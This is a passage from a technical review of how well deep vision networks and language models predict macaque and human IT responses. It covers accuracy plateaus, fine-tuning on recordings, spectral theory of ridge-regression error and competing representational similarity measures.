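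The trend lines in the 2025 paper rise before they fall, so they must follow the best score at each level of accuracy rather than a strict Pareto frontier. Such lines have a weaker form of the same problem, because the best of a hundred networks will usually score higher than the best of ten. The lines can therefore drop at the highest accuracies just because few networks are that accurate.

The individual examples in the two papers are closer to a plateau than a decline, since in each a much more accurate model predicted neural responses only as well as a less accurate one. In the 2023 paper, a small ConvNeXt with 74.3 percent accuracy predicted the face patches as well as a large ResNet with 84.9 percent. In the 2025 paper, EVA-02, which is more accurate than people, predicted IT only as well as a MobileNet from 2019. Even the 2025 abstract describes alignment as "plateauing—and in some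 cases worsening".

Both groups therefore agree that predictions of IT stop improving once accuracy exceeds about 70 percent. The evidence that they generally get worse above that level is weaker. A direct test would correlate accuracy with prediction scores on the same IT recordings for all networks above 70 percent, not only the best ones.

### Eight datasets

The broadest study so far, by Gokce and colleagues, also found a plateau. It uses three sets of macaque recordings (the Majaj data, TVSD and a set from V1 and V2) and five sets of human data (two fMRI, two EEG and one MEG, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces). In all eight, alignment rose with training compute, training data and network size, then leveled off. As before, additional data helped more than additional parameters.

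To test whether the plateau was specific to their own networks, the group fitted the curves to the roughly 600 controlled networks and then checked them against 12 existing models that were not used in the fit. The 12 included CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images alone. Some had been trained on more than two billion images, compared with at most 1.4 million for the controlled networks. All 12 followed the curves, and even the models trained on the most data remained on the plateau.

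Architecture mattered mainly when data were scarce. CORnet-S, a compact network with feedback designed by Brain-Score's developers, reached high alignment after very little training, while vision transformers needed many more images. As training increased, the gap narrowed and some transformers overtook CORnet-S. A design closer to the brain's may therefore give an early advantage that a less constrained network can overcome with enough data.

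Accuracy still correlated strongly with prediction over the full range of networks, and more strongly in later visual areas. For networks trained on ImageNet, the correlation in the Majaj data was 0.70 for V4 and 0.83 for IT. In TVSD it rose from 0.62 in V1 to 0.78 in V4 and 0.82 in IT. These correlations can coexist with the break at 70 percent because they include networks that were trained on only a few photographs per category and could barely classify anything.

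Among the more accurate networks alone, the group still found a correlation of 0.67 between accuracy and average alignment across the eight datasets. However, they counted every network with at least 40 percent accuracy as highly accurate. A rise in alignment between 40 and 70 percent accuracy could produce this correlation even if alignment did not improve above 70. The result confirms that accuracy helps well beyond the level of a poor classifier, but it does not show whether accuracy still helps above 70 percent, which is the range in dispute.

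### Training on neural recordings

If more photographs no longer help, the network could learn from the brain itself. Gokce and colleagues did this by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training of a finished network with a new goal:

1. They fitted a linear map from the network's features to the recordings, as in an ordinary encoding model.
2. They froze the map and adjusted the network's own weights so that its predictions came closer to the recorded responses.
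3. They alternated this with batches of ImageNet photographs, so that the network would not forget how to classify.

The main experiments trained ViT-S, a small vision transformer, on one dataset at a time. For TVSD, the training signal was the IT responses.

Prediction improved steadily with the amount of neural data and had not leveled off at the size of current datasets, but the gains were small. Average alignment over all datasets rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3 to 76.9 percent. For a larger transformer, alignment rose from 0.539 to 0.547. ResNet-50 and a small ConvNeXt gained little and got worse on some datasets.

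The gains from neural training seem to be real. When the group shuffled the recordings so that each picture had the wrong responses, alignment fell. Training on one dataset usually improved alignment on others too, by up to 0.01 to 0.02, even when the training data came from human brain scans and the other dataset from EEG. A network that had memorized quirks of one set of electrodes or one scanner would not improve on the others. Training on later visual areas such as IT helped more than training on early ones.

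Gokce and colleagues conclude that the plateau reflects the limits of learning from photographs, not a limit of the architecture. The direction of their results supports this, but a gain of 0.006 on a score of 0.529 leaves most of the gap to a perfect score. Training more intensively, with a much higher learning rate and five times as many passes through the data, lowered average alignment by 0.058. Alignment fell by 0.16 on the dataset the network had trained on, which suggests that the network was fitting the training responses at the expense of features that work for new pictures.

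Training on IT might have benefits besides better prediction of IT. Dapello, Kar and colleagues reported in 2023 that aligning a network with macaque IT makes its behavior more like that of people and makes it more resistant to adversarial examples. Gokce and colleagues cite this work as an example of such benefits, and they adopted its practice of slightly shifting, rotating and resizing the pictures during training. Such a result is more interesting than a small rise in a neural score, because neither human errors nor resistance to attack is part of the IT recordings. It would mean that IT responses contain information about how to recognize objects that is missing from category labels.

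The evidence is mixed on whether robust networks resemble IT more than ordinary networks do, even if learning from IT makes a network robust. Gokce and Schrimpf found that a short period of adversarial training improved alignment, but only by about as much as their curves predict for the additional compute. Linsley and colleagues found no advantage for the 15 robust networks in their face-patch data. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) measured how well the decisions of classifiers that read a network's features agreed, picture by picture, with those of classifiers that read V4 and IT activity. Nine adversarially trained networks were no closer to the monkeys than ordinary networks were, although adversarial training had made them much less similar to the ordinary networks.

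### More data for the map

The largest improvements in the study of eight datasets came from the map between network and brain, with the network itself unchanged. Scores rose with each doubling of the number of pictures used to fit the map, and the group described this rise with the formula

*S* = *E* − *A* × *F*^(−*α*)

where *S* is the score, *F* the number of pictures and *E* the level that the score would approach with unlimited pictures. For TVSD, *E* was a little above 0.9. For the *Natural Scenes Dataset*, a large set of human fMRI scans, it was about 0.8. For the other four datasets in this analysis, it was 1, so the curves give no sign of a limit below a perfect score. Those four are noisy datasets that are still far from any limit, and an extrapolation over such a distance is little more than a guess.

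Gokce and colleagues also improved prediction by using a different kind of map. The linear map gives every feature at every position in the picture its own weight. Their attention map first learns which parts of the picture to use, then applies a much smaller linear map to the result. Averaged over V1, V4 and IT, the TVSD score was 0.801 with the linear map and 0.844 with a separate attention map for each monkey. Sharing the first step between the two monkeys raised the score only to 0.846. A small nonlinear network that used features averaged over the whole picture scored just 0.665, so flexibility alone does not explain the gain. The network presumably scored lower because averaging removes information about where things are.

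The attention map therefore raised the TVSD score by more than 0.04, several times as much as fine-tuning raised average alignment. When a network scores 0.80, its features may already contain some of the information needed to make up the missing 0.20, in a form that the linear map cannot use or would need more pictures to find. If so, the plateau in scores partly reflects how much a linear map can extract from a limited number of pictures.

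### Changing the shape of the features

Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (August 2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, used IT recordings only to evaluate their finished networks, not to train them. They changed how a network distributes its variance, which is one factor in its score under ridge regression.

The network was a ResNet-50 trained without labels on 100 ImageNet photographs from each of 1,000 categories. Training penalized one layer if the variances of its principal components did not fall at a chosen rate from each component to the next. If the variance of the *i*th component is proportional to *i*^(−*α*), an *α* of 1 means that the tenth component has a tenth of the variance of the first. A larger *α* concentrates the variance in fewer components.

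They then measured prediction in both directions on the Majaj data, keeping only sites with a split-half reliability above 0.7. Forward predictivity, the usual measure, is how well network features predict IT sites, and reverse predictivity is how well IT sites predict network units. With the strongest penalty and the largest *α*, reverse predictivity rose from 12 to 29 percent of the variance, while forward predictivity fell. The harmonic mean of the two rose from about 20 to 31 percent.

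Kostousov and colleagues report figures that imply forward predictivity fell from about 60 percent to about 33 percent, although they describe the fall as modest. The first value is calculated from a reverse score of 12 and a harmonic mean of 20, and the second from a reverse score of 29 and a mean of 31. These estimates are rough because the published numbers are rounded and summarize several networks. Rounding alone could lower the starting value to about 46 percent, which would still mean a loss of more than a quarter.

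The fall in forward predictivity agrees with Elmoznino and Bonner's finding that layers with variance spread over more directions predict IT better. Concentrating the variance leaves fewer strong features for predicting an IT site, and those that remain are easier to predict from 168 sites. However, forward predictivity depended more on the strength of the penalty than on the value of *α* that a network reached, so the penalty probably changed the features in other ways too. These networks became worse models of IT by the usual score but better ones by the combined score. The experiment covers one layer of one architecture and one set of recordings.

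## Why very different networks get nearly the same score

Networks with very different designs predict IT about equally well. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, scored 15 networks on Brain-Score's public recordings. Eleven were convolutional and four were vision transformers, which use attention to mix information between image patches. The standard deviation of their scores was only 0.016 for IT, 0.021 for V2 and 0.023 for V4. In V1, however, the VOneNets, whose first stage imitates known properties of V1 neurons, scored clearly higher than the rest.

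These networks may all resemble IT equally, or the method may not distinguish good models from poor ones. IT recordings alone can't show which is true, because nobody knows the right model of IT. Han and colleagues therefore replaced the monkey recordings with the responses of a network whose design they knew.

### A network in place of the brain

Their test works as follows:

1. Choose a target network, such as ResNet18, show it the 3,200 Majaj pictures and record the activations of 3,000 units in one layer. These units play the part of the IT sites.
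2. Choose six candidates: AlexNet, VGG11, ResNet18, CORnet-S, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. The candidate ResNet18 has the same architecture as the target and the same training data, but its training started from different random weights.
3. Predict each target unit from each layer of each candidate with ridge regression, and take the median correlation on held-out pictures.
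4. Compare the candidates by their best layers. If the method works, the second ResNet18 should win.

This test is much easier than comparing models with a brain, because the activations contain no noise and one of the candidates has exactly the right architecture. The sample is also larger than brain recordings would provide. Han and colleagues estimate that sampling a layer as sparsely as electrodes sample visual cortex would yield between 1 and 200 units.

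The right architecture had the highest score for most target layers, but a wrong one scored higher for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. CORnet-S predicted some layers of ResNet18 better than the second ResNet18 did, so a researcher who trusted the scores would have wrongly concluded that the target is recurrent, meaning that it feeds its output back into itself, as CORnet-S does. The mistake is understandable because a recurrent network resembles a ResNet that reuses the same weights in successive layers, although ResNet18 has separate weights in each. For several other layers, the wrong architectures did not score significantly lower than the right one.

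AlexNet also predicted the monkey recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet, or slightly better. Han and colleagues infer that these scores may already be close to the limit of what they can reveal about architecture. The recordings may partly explain this result, because most IT sites pool the spikes of several neurons, which could hide peculiarities that a single network unit would show. Even so, a model's score can't be strong evidence that it shares an architecture with IT if two networks with the same architecture score no higher.

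The choice of pictures mattered too. To measure its effect, Han and colleagues used an identifiability index:

(*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*)

where *a* is the score of the matching candidate and *b* the average score of the others. If the match scores 0.8 and the others average 0.6, the index is 0.2/1.4, or 0.14. The index was higher for photographs and for the Majaj renderings than for the textures and noise patterns that Brain-Score uses for V1 and V2, even in early layers. However, there were only 135 textures and at least 3,000 pictures in each of the other sets, so the number of pictures may explain part of the difference. Photographs from the web worked as well as the ImageNet photographs on which the networks had trained, or better.

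With centered kernel alignment, a measure that fits no weights, the right network always ranked first, though sometimes by a small margin. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) raises the same problem for behavior, where the best-fitting model is not necessarily the right one when researchers fit models flexibly.

### Convolution or attention

Neuroscientists seldom expect a candidate network to match the brain in every detail, and are more likely to ask whether the brain does something like convolution or attention. To test whether comparing models can answer that question, Han and colleagues left each target's exact match out of the candidates. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers with three target networks, two convolutional (VGG13 and ResNet34) and one transformer (ViT-L/16).

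Regression showed no significant difference between the two types of candidate in three layers of VGG13, six of ResNet34 and one of the transformer. In most other layers the average scores differed, but the scores of individual networks overlapped in almost all of them. A study's answer could therefore depend on which networks it included, and someone who compared two convolutional networks with two transformers could easily pick the wrong type.

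A model can even predict IT responses best by using operations that no neuron is likely to perform. Han and colleagues point to a 2021 study by Chang and colleagues, in which a morphable model was the best predictor of IT responses to faces. This model describes a face by how its shape and appearance differ from those of an average face. To do this, it has to line up corresponding points on different faces, and it is not clear how neurons and synapses would do that.

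### How fitting evens out the scores

In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) measured how much of the similarity between the networks' scores comes from the fitting. Their nine convolutional networks had 8 to 201 layers and 1.2 million to 138 million parameters. The brain data were fMRI scans of the human counterpart of IT in 24 people viewing 62 pictures of faces, objects and places.

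Storrs and colleagues measured how different the patterns of brain activity were for every pair of pictures, instead of predicting individual responses. This gave 1,891 numbers, which they compared with the corresponding numbers for a network. The comparison can be made without any fitting, or after giving a weight to each of a layer's first 100 principal components and then to each layer. They chose the weights using some pictures and people and tested them on others.

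| Network | Explainable variance, average of nine networks |
|---|---|
| Untrained, components not reweighted | 12% |
| Only trained, or only reweighted | about 20% each |
| Trained and reweighted | 48% |

Training gives a network useful features, but apparently not in the proportions found in IT. Storrs and colleagues describe this possibility as "the right features in the wrong proportions". Networks A and B in the earlier example differed in the proportions of their features, and reweighting corrects this kind of imbalance.

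Reweighting the components also removed most of the differences between networks. Beforehand, 8 of the 36 pairs of trained networks differed by more than the normal variation between people, and afterwards none did. Before reweighting, networks that scored relatively well untrained also tended to score well after training, which suggests that some architectures had an advantage, but this relationship disappeared too. Neither a network's depth nor its ImageNet accuracy predicted how well it matched IT.

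MobileNet was the worst of the nine networks when untrained and not reweighted, and the best when trained and reweighted.

These data could not have revealed small differences between networks. There were only 62 pictures, each an object or scene cut out on a gray background, and the scans were so noisy that even a perfect model could explain only about 16 percent of the raw variance. Reweighting can also adjust one set of features to match quite different targets. After reweighting, the nine networks predicted V1 well too, although V1 and IT represent the pictures quite differently. One person's IT data correlated with the group's IT data at 0.38, but with the group's V1 data at only 0.16. Still, the reweighted layers that predicted V1 best came earlier in the networks than those that predicted IT best, so the fit did reflect something real about the two areas.

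### What untrained networks predict

An untrained network has an architecture but random weights, so its score measures how well a network can predict neural responses before it has learned anything. The untrained network in the table above scores 12 percent, and Gokce and Schrimpf's untrained ResNets also have neural scores above zero, because random filters still respond to contrast, size and position.

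Only the part of a score above this baseline can be credited to learning. The baseline also depends on how many units the regression can combine to predict each neuron. According to *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026), trained networks are generally easier to distinguish from random ones when the regression can use only a few units per neuron.

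Very different networks get nearly the same score because an ordinary linear map is largely insensitive to how a network stores information. One network might have a single unit that behaves exactly like a given neuron, while another has the same signal spread across all its units. A weighted sum can recover the signal from both, so the two networks make identical predictions for every picture. If the map can use only a few units, it can't recover the signal from the second network.

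### Where the prediction error comes from

*A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, by Canatar, Feather and colleagues, explains mathematically how different networks can reach the same score. The theory divides a network's features into directions, their principal components. Two quantities describe each direction *i*:

- *σᵢ*, the eigenvalue, is the variance of the features along the direction.
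- *Wᵢ*, the alignment, is the share of the variation in the neural responses that follows the same pattern across pictures. These shares add up to 1.

The eigenvalues depend only on the network and the pictures. The alignments also depend on the brain. Ridge regression learns the directions with large eigenvalues first, so a network does well if most of the neural variation lies along them. The expected error on new pictures, as a fraction of the variation in the responses, is

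error = Σ *WᵢEᵢ*, with *Eᵢ* = *κ*² / [(1 − *γ*)(*nσᵢ* + *κ*)²]

Here *n* is again the number of training pictures. *Eᵢ* determines how much of the variation along direction *i* the regression fails to predict. With no training pictures it equals 1, and with unlimited pictures it falls to 0 for every direction in which the features vary at all. It is smaller for directions with larger eigenvalues.

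The other two quantities, *κ* and *γ*, are the same for every direction. They depend on all the eigenvalues together, on *n* and on the ridge penalty *λ*:

*κ* = *λ* + *κ* Σ *σᵢ*/(*nσᵢ* + *κ*)

*γ* = Σ *nσᵢ*²/(*nσᵢ* + *κ*)²

The equation for *κ* has *κ* on both sides, so it must be solved numerically. *κ* acts as an effective penalty. The regression learns a direction well when *nσᵢ* is much larger than *κ*, and barely learns it when *nσᵢ* is much smaller.

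Canatar and colleagues checked the formula on 516 layers from 32 networks, using the Majaj data for IT. Its predictions closely matched the measured errors (*R*² = 0.97). The theory assumes noise-free responses and many pictures, and the match gets worse when few pictures remain for testing.

### Two routes to the same error

Suppose two networks each have 100 directions and a total variance of 100. In the flat network, every direction has a variance of 1. In the steep network, ten directions have a variance of 9 each, and the other 90 share the remaining variance of 10. Both networks are fitted on 100 pictures with a ridge penalty of 50.

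For the flat network, the formulas give *κ* = 100 and *γ* = 0.25, so *Eᵢ* is 0.33 in every direction. For the steep network, *κ* is about 65 and *γ* about 0.11, so *Eᵢ* is 0.005 in the strong directions and 0.81 in the weak ones. The total error then depends on where the neural responses vary:

| Neural variation along the steep network's strong directions | Error of the flat network | Error of the steep network |
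|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| 60% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.33 | 0.005 |

In the middle row, the two networks get the same score for different reasons. The steep network succeeds because its few strong directions happen to be ones that matter to the brain. The flat network doesn't need this match because it represents everything moderately well.

Whether networks tie, and how they rank, also depends on the amount of data. With the same 60 percent alignment and only 20 training pictures, the steep network has the lower error, 0.58 against 0.83. With 1,000 pictures, the flat network has the lower error, 0.003 against 0.045. Canatar and colleagues show that this reversal happens in practice. Among the layers they plotted, a late layer of ResNet18 had the lowest error for IT with few training pictures and the highest with many.

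To see which route real networks take, Canatar and colleagues combined the eigenvalues of one network with the alignments of another, using a trained and an untrained ResNet-50, and calculated the hybrid's error. The untrained network's eigenvalues fell off much faster, but this hardly affected how well it predicted IT. The alignments accounted for almost all the benefit of training. They were also the main reason late layers predicted IT better than early ones. This is evidence that training on photographs moves a network's main directions toward those that matter in IT, as supporters of these models would hope.

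Canatar and colleagues also measured whether a network's error came from a few directions or from many. An error of 0.3 could come from one direction that the regression misses badly, or from 100 directions that contribute 0.003 each. Adversarially trained networks had about the same IT error as ordinary ones, but their errors were concentrated in fewer directions. However, the researchers had expected more variety of this kind among networks with the same error. Real vision networks seem to cover only part of the range that the formula allows.

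Networks with equal scores can also differ in practical use. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks that predict neurons accurately vary widely in how well the images they generate control those neurons.

### Does a high score only mean many dimensions?

The flat network in the example has an advantage when the brain's directions are unknown, because it covers so many. Elmoznino and Bonner measure this coverage by effective dimensionality:

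(Σ *σᵢ*)² / Σ *σᵢ*²

The flat network has an effective dimensionality of 100 and the steep one about 12, although both have 100 directions.

The link that Elmoznino and Bonner found between dimensionality and IT prediction held when they compared only layers at the same depth, and when they compared only untrained networks. In the layers that predicted IT best, the variance of the *i*th component fell roughly as 1/*i*, much more slowly than in the layers that predicted it worst. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models of mouse V1, where those whose variance fell faster predicted less well.

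Simulations by Elmoznino and Bonner show why high-dimensional models could predict neurons better without any special resemblance to the brain. They treated the brain and the model as two samples from a large set of possible image properties. A model with one dimension can predict a neuron only if that dimension happens to be the right one, whereas a model with hundreds is likely to include some of the right ones by chance. This would hold even if the brain's own code had few dimensions, so Elmoznino and Bonner draw no conclusion about the dimensionality of IT.

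Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2024) argue in *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About the Brain?* that neuroscientists never agreed on what makes a model good, adopted neural predictivity as a substitute and then optimized it. In their view, the resulting rankings mostly show which features suit linear regression. They call this a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it.

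The main example comes from outside vision. Grid cells are neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves. Several groups had reported that networks develop similar units when they learn to track their position, and that these networks predict the activity of mouse neurons almost as well as another mouse's neurons do. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete found that such networks almost never develop grid-like units unless researchers choose training targets that produce them. Even then, the units lack key properties of real grid cells. Schaeffer suggests that the networks predict well simply because they have more dimensions than the alternative models.

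The criticism is a good reason to doubt small differences between scores, but dimensionality alone does not explain the scores for IT. If it did, giving the untrained ResNet-50 the eigenvalues of the trained one should have greatly improved its predictions, but it barely changed them.

Canatar and colleagues also found no strong correlation between effective dimensionality and error in any visual area when they used all of a layer's activations. The correlation for IT appeared only when they averaged each filter's activations over the whole picture, as Elmoznino and Bonner had done. Elmoznino and Bonner also found a relationship without averaging, but it was weaker, and most of the networks they tested were ResNets. Dimensionality may therefore help explain why one ResNet layer predicts IT better than another, but it may not explain high scores in general.

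High dimensionality may also help an animal learn to recognize unfamiliar objects. Elmoznino and Bonner had networks learn 50 new categories from 50 pictures each, using a simple rule that assigns a picture to the category with the nearest average. Networks with more dimensions were considerably more accurate. If animals benefit in the same way, high dimensionality would be a real similarity between the networks and the brain, not merely a product of the regression.

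### Keeping object and scene apart

Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, propose a property more specific than dimensionality, which they call factorization. A network that recognizes a car in any position could discard the position, making it invariant to position. Or it could factorize the two by representing position along different directions from the car's identity, so that a linear readout can recover either one without interference from the other.

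In monkeys, one study found that the identity of an object becomes more factorized from its pose and background in higher visual areas. The study also tested a variety of networks against 12 sets of neural and behavioral data from monkeys and people. The networks that most strongly factorized lighting, background, viewpoint and pose tended to match the data best, while invariance predicted the match less consistently.

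This fits the weak result of Yamins and colleagues' hypothetical model built only from category labels. But the evidence is a correlation across networks, and factorized variables are by definition easy to read out with a weighted sum, so some of the networks' advantage could come from the linear map, as it could with dimensionality. The monkey result is stronger evidence that factorization matters in IT, because it does not depend on fitting a network to the recordings.

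### Language models that predict monkey neurons

Conwell, McMahon and colleagues (2025), in *Monkey See, Model Knew*, tested whether even language models, which never received the pictures, could predict IT responses. For each of 1,000 photographs of natural scenes, a language model turned five human-written captions into lists of numbers. They averaged the five lists to get the photograph's features, then fitted ridge regressions to the responses to 500 photographs and tested them on the other 500.

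The recordings came from 394 IT sites in five macaques and 34 V1 sites in a sixth. The comparison also included 13 networks trained on images alone and 10 trained on images and text together:

| Features | IT score | V1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Images alone | 0.441 | 0.341 |
| Images and text | 0.415 | 0.348 |
| Captions alone | 0.338 | 0.107 |

With captions alone, the language models reached about three quarters of the vision networks' IT score. The two types of model scored even closer together in the corresponding part of the human brain, at 0.332 and 0.365. Their predictions of IT also rose and fell together after a picture appeared, so there was no sign that the language models captured a separate, later stage of the response.

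Other researchers had taken the success of language models at predicting human brain responses as a sign that language shapes human vision. Conwell and colleagues argue that language is probably not the explanation, because monkeys have no language. They suggest that captions and visual cortex both reflect the same structure in the visual world. For example, kitchens contain stoves and beaches contain people in swimwear, and both a caption writer and a visual system can pick up on these patterns.

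The result is a problem for anyone who uses IT scores to judge vision models, because a model can get a fairly high score without doing any of the visual processing that IT depends on, as long as its features contain enough of the same information about the picture. The language models have no stage that turns pixels into objects. People did that step when they looked at the photographs and wrote the captions.

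Regression can't predict every brain area well from every model. The language models did poorly in V1, where responses depend on details that captions leave out, although this comparison rests on one monkey. In IT, they still did worse than the vision networks. Conwell and colleagues also predicted the IT responses from the best vision network, the best language model and the human brain scans together. The vision network alone accounted for about 12 percent of the variance that the three explained jointly, while the language model added almost nothing beyond the other two.

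The photographs probably helped the language models too. They show everyday scenes that can be summarized in a sentence, such as a man on a surfboard or a dog on a sofa. Much of what distinguishes these pictures from one another in IT also appears in their captions, so a score based on them cannot separate a model given the image from one given only the caption. Conwell and colleagues call for recordings with material that goes beyond what a model can learn from image statistics.

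## Other similarity measures and how strict a mapping should be

An ordinary linear map hides many differences between networks. To distinguish networks, researchers can restrict the map or compare a network with a brain without fitting a map. The neuroscientist Alex Williams writes in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* that a recent review found well over 30 similarity measures in use. The measures differ mainly in which changes to a population leave the score unchanged.

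In the formulas below, *X* and *Y* are tables of responses to the same *n* pictures, with one row per picture and one column per neuron or unit. Column *i* of *X* is *xᵢ*, column *j* of *Y* is *yⱼ*, and every column has a mean of zero.

### Matching single neurons

The strictest common measure, one-to-one matching, pairs each neuron in one population with a different neuron in the other:

score = max over *π* of (1/*N*) Σ corr(*xᵢ*, *y*_*π*(*i*))

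Here *π* is a way of pairing the *N* neurons, and the score is the average correlation under the best pairing. Reordering the neurons or multiplying one neuron's responses by a positive number doesn't change the score, but mixing the signals of several neurons does.

One-to-one matching needs populations of equal size. Matching each neuron in *X* to its most similar neuron in *Y*, even if several share the same match, removes this requirement, but it makes a large enough population look similar to everything. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) gives an example. Suppose *X* and *Y* have three neurons each, and a third population *Z* contains copies of all six. *X* and *Y* then both match *Z* perfectly, even if they have nothing in common with each other.

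Their alternative, soft matching, comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods between warehouses at the lowest cost. Each neuron in *X* has 1/*Nₓ* units of goods to send, and each neuron in *Y* must receive 1/*N_y* units. The score is

score = max over *P* of Σ *Pᵢⱼ* corr(*xᵢ*, *yⱼ*)

where *Pᵢⱼ* is the amount that goes from neuron *i* to neuron *j*. In the example, half of what *X* sends has to go to neurons in *Z* that it doesn't resemble, so the score is 0.5. For populations of equal size, soft matching gives the same result as one-to-one matching. It is unaffected by the same changes, and also by copying every neuron the same number of times. Kazemian counts the equal shares as a drawback, because even a unit with no counterpart has to go somewhere. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) extends the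 method to whole networks by softly matching layers as well as neurons.

### Rotations, linear maps and nonlinear maps

Each picture can also be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Rotating the whole cloud of points changes what every single neuron responds to, but the distances between pictures stay the same. Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one cloud until it lies as close as possible to the other:

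*d* = min over *Q* of ‖*X* − *YQ*‖

where *Q* is a rotation or reflection and both tables have first been scaled to an overall size of 1. Rotating, reflecting or rescaling a whole population leaves *d* unchanged. Rescaling one neuron does not, because it stretches the cloud along one axis.

Linear regression allows stretching too. It minimizes ‖*Y* − *XW*‖² over all tables of weights *W*, so without a penalty any invertible linear transformation of *X* leaves the predictions unchanged. Ridge regression is more sensitive to stretching because its penalty makes weak features harder to use.

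A nonlinear map replaces *XW* with *g*(*X*), where *g* might be a network of several layers, and minimizes ‖*Y* − *g*(*X*)‖². With enough data and a flexible enough *g*, even an invertible nonlinear transformation of *X* doesn't change the score. The score then measures little more than whether *X* contains the information needed to predict *Y*.

Every one-to-one pairing is a rotation or reflection, every rotation or reflection is a linear map, and every linear map is a special case of *g*.

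### Comparing pictures with pictures

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) needs no correspondence between neurons. For every pair of pictures, it calculates how different the two response patterns are, which gives a list of *n*(*n* − 1)/2 numbers for each population. The score is the correlation between the two lists:

RSA = corr(*D_X*, *D_Y*)

Storrs and colleagues compared networks with human IT in this way. If the dissimilarities are ordinary distances, RSA, like Procrustes distance, is unaffected by rotating, reflecting or rescaling a whole population. Many studies instead use one minus the correlation between the two response patterns. Computing that correlation subtracts each picture's average across neurons, so a rotation can change the result.

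Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses similarities between pictures instead of differences. Its usual linear form starts from the table *K_X* = *XX*ᵀ, in which each entry is the sum of the products of two pictures' responses, neuron by neuron. CKA is then the cosine of the angle between two such tables:

CKA = Σ *K_X K_Y* / √(Σ *K_X*² × Σ *K_Y*²)

where each sum runs over all entries. The same three changes leave it unaffected. According to Williams, RSA and CKA are formally equivalent once RSA includes a step that subtracts the mean.

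### Three small populations

Three populations built from the features *f*₁ = (1, 1, −1, −1) and *f*₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1) in the earlier ridge regression example can show how the measures give different results. Population P has two neurons, which respond as *f*₁ and *f*₂. Population Q is P rotated by 45 degrees, so its neurons respond as (*f*₁ + *f*₂)/√2 and (*f*₁ − *f*₂)/√2. Population R has the same neurons as P, but the second responds a tenth as strongly.

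| Measure | P and Q | P and R |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one or soft matching | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes, as a similarity (1 − *d*²/2) | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| RSA, with ordinary distances | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| CKA | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Linear regression without a penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If P is the brain, R is the better model by one-to-one matching, and Q is the better model by Procrustes distance, RSA and CKA. Linear regression can't distinguish them. These results are all valid. They differ because matching tests whether single neurons respond alike, while RSA and CKA test whether the two populations arrange the pictures alike. A researcher has to decide which of these similarities a model of IT should reproduce.

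### Changing the measure changes the ranking

Khosla and Williams compared linear regression with soft matching on fMRI data from four people who had seen 1,000 photographs three times each. They tested four networks, which were AlexNet, ResNet-50, a vision transformer and a hybrid that feeds ResNet features into a transformer. Linear regression gave all four similar scores, both in the higher part of the ventral stream and in two other visual streams that researchers associate with action and social perception. Under soft matching, the convolutional networks matched the ventral stream better than the transformers did, and all four networks matched it better than they matched the other streams.

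Khosla and Williams point out that this agrees with intuition, since the networks had learned to recognize objects. But it is risky to prefer a measure because it agrees with intuition when the aim is to test that intuition. Four networks are also too few to settle whether convolution or attention is closer to the brain.

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024), different measures also ranked recurrent networks differently against recordings from two frontal areas of the monkey brain. Across a large collection of networks, Soni and colleagues found correlations of 0.73 between ridge and RSA scores, 0.67 between ridge and CKA, and 0.64 between RSA and CKA. With correlations of that size, the measures will often rank networks with close scores differently. The choice of measure could also affect broad trends. *Quantifying task-relevant representational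 similarity using decision variable correlation* notes that Brain-Score rose with accuracy before leveling off, whereas a study using RSA found that more complex models matched human brain activity less well. The two studies also used different data, so the measure may not be the only cause.

Measures that don't reweight features suggest a much larger gap between networks and macaque IT than measures that do. *Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings* (Leutenegger, 2026) applied RSA to the Majaj recordings. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 0.25, against a ceiling of 0.79 estimated by splitting the sites into halves. Leutenegger later corrected a software error that had changed the order of some smaller networks but hardly affected the ResNet-50. The low score fits the finding of Storrs and colleagues that a trained network matches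 human IT much better once its features are reweighted.

Some conclusions hold when the measure changes. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* reports that the features shared by many networks are also the most similar to human visual cortex. This held with ridge regression, unpenalized regression and a one-to-one mapping.

### What would make a measure the right one

*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) points out that researchers have no independent standard for what a good similarity score would be, so they mostly compare one measure with another. It also argues that the choice of conditions, such as which pictures to show, can affect the conclusion more than the choice of measure does.

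Researchers have proposed several outside standards:

- A measure should group networks of the same family together. By this standard, *Measuring the Measures* (2025) found that stricter measures do better than looser ones, although it acknowledges that networks from different families may really have similar representations.
- A measure should separate networks that behave differently, which is the standard in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024).
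- A measure should find the same brain area in two people more alike than two different areas. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) applied this to human fMRI data. A combination of several measures separated the areas nearly five times as well as the best single one, as measured by d′.

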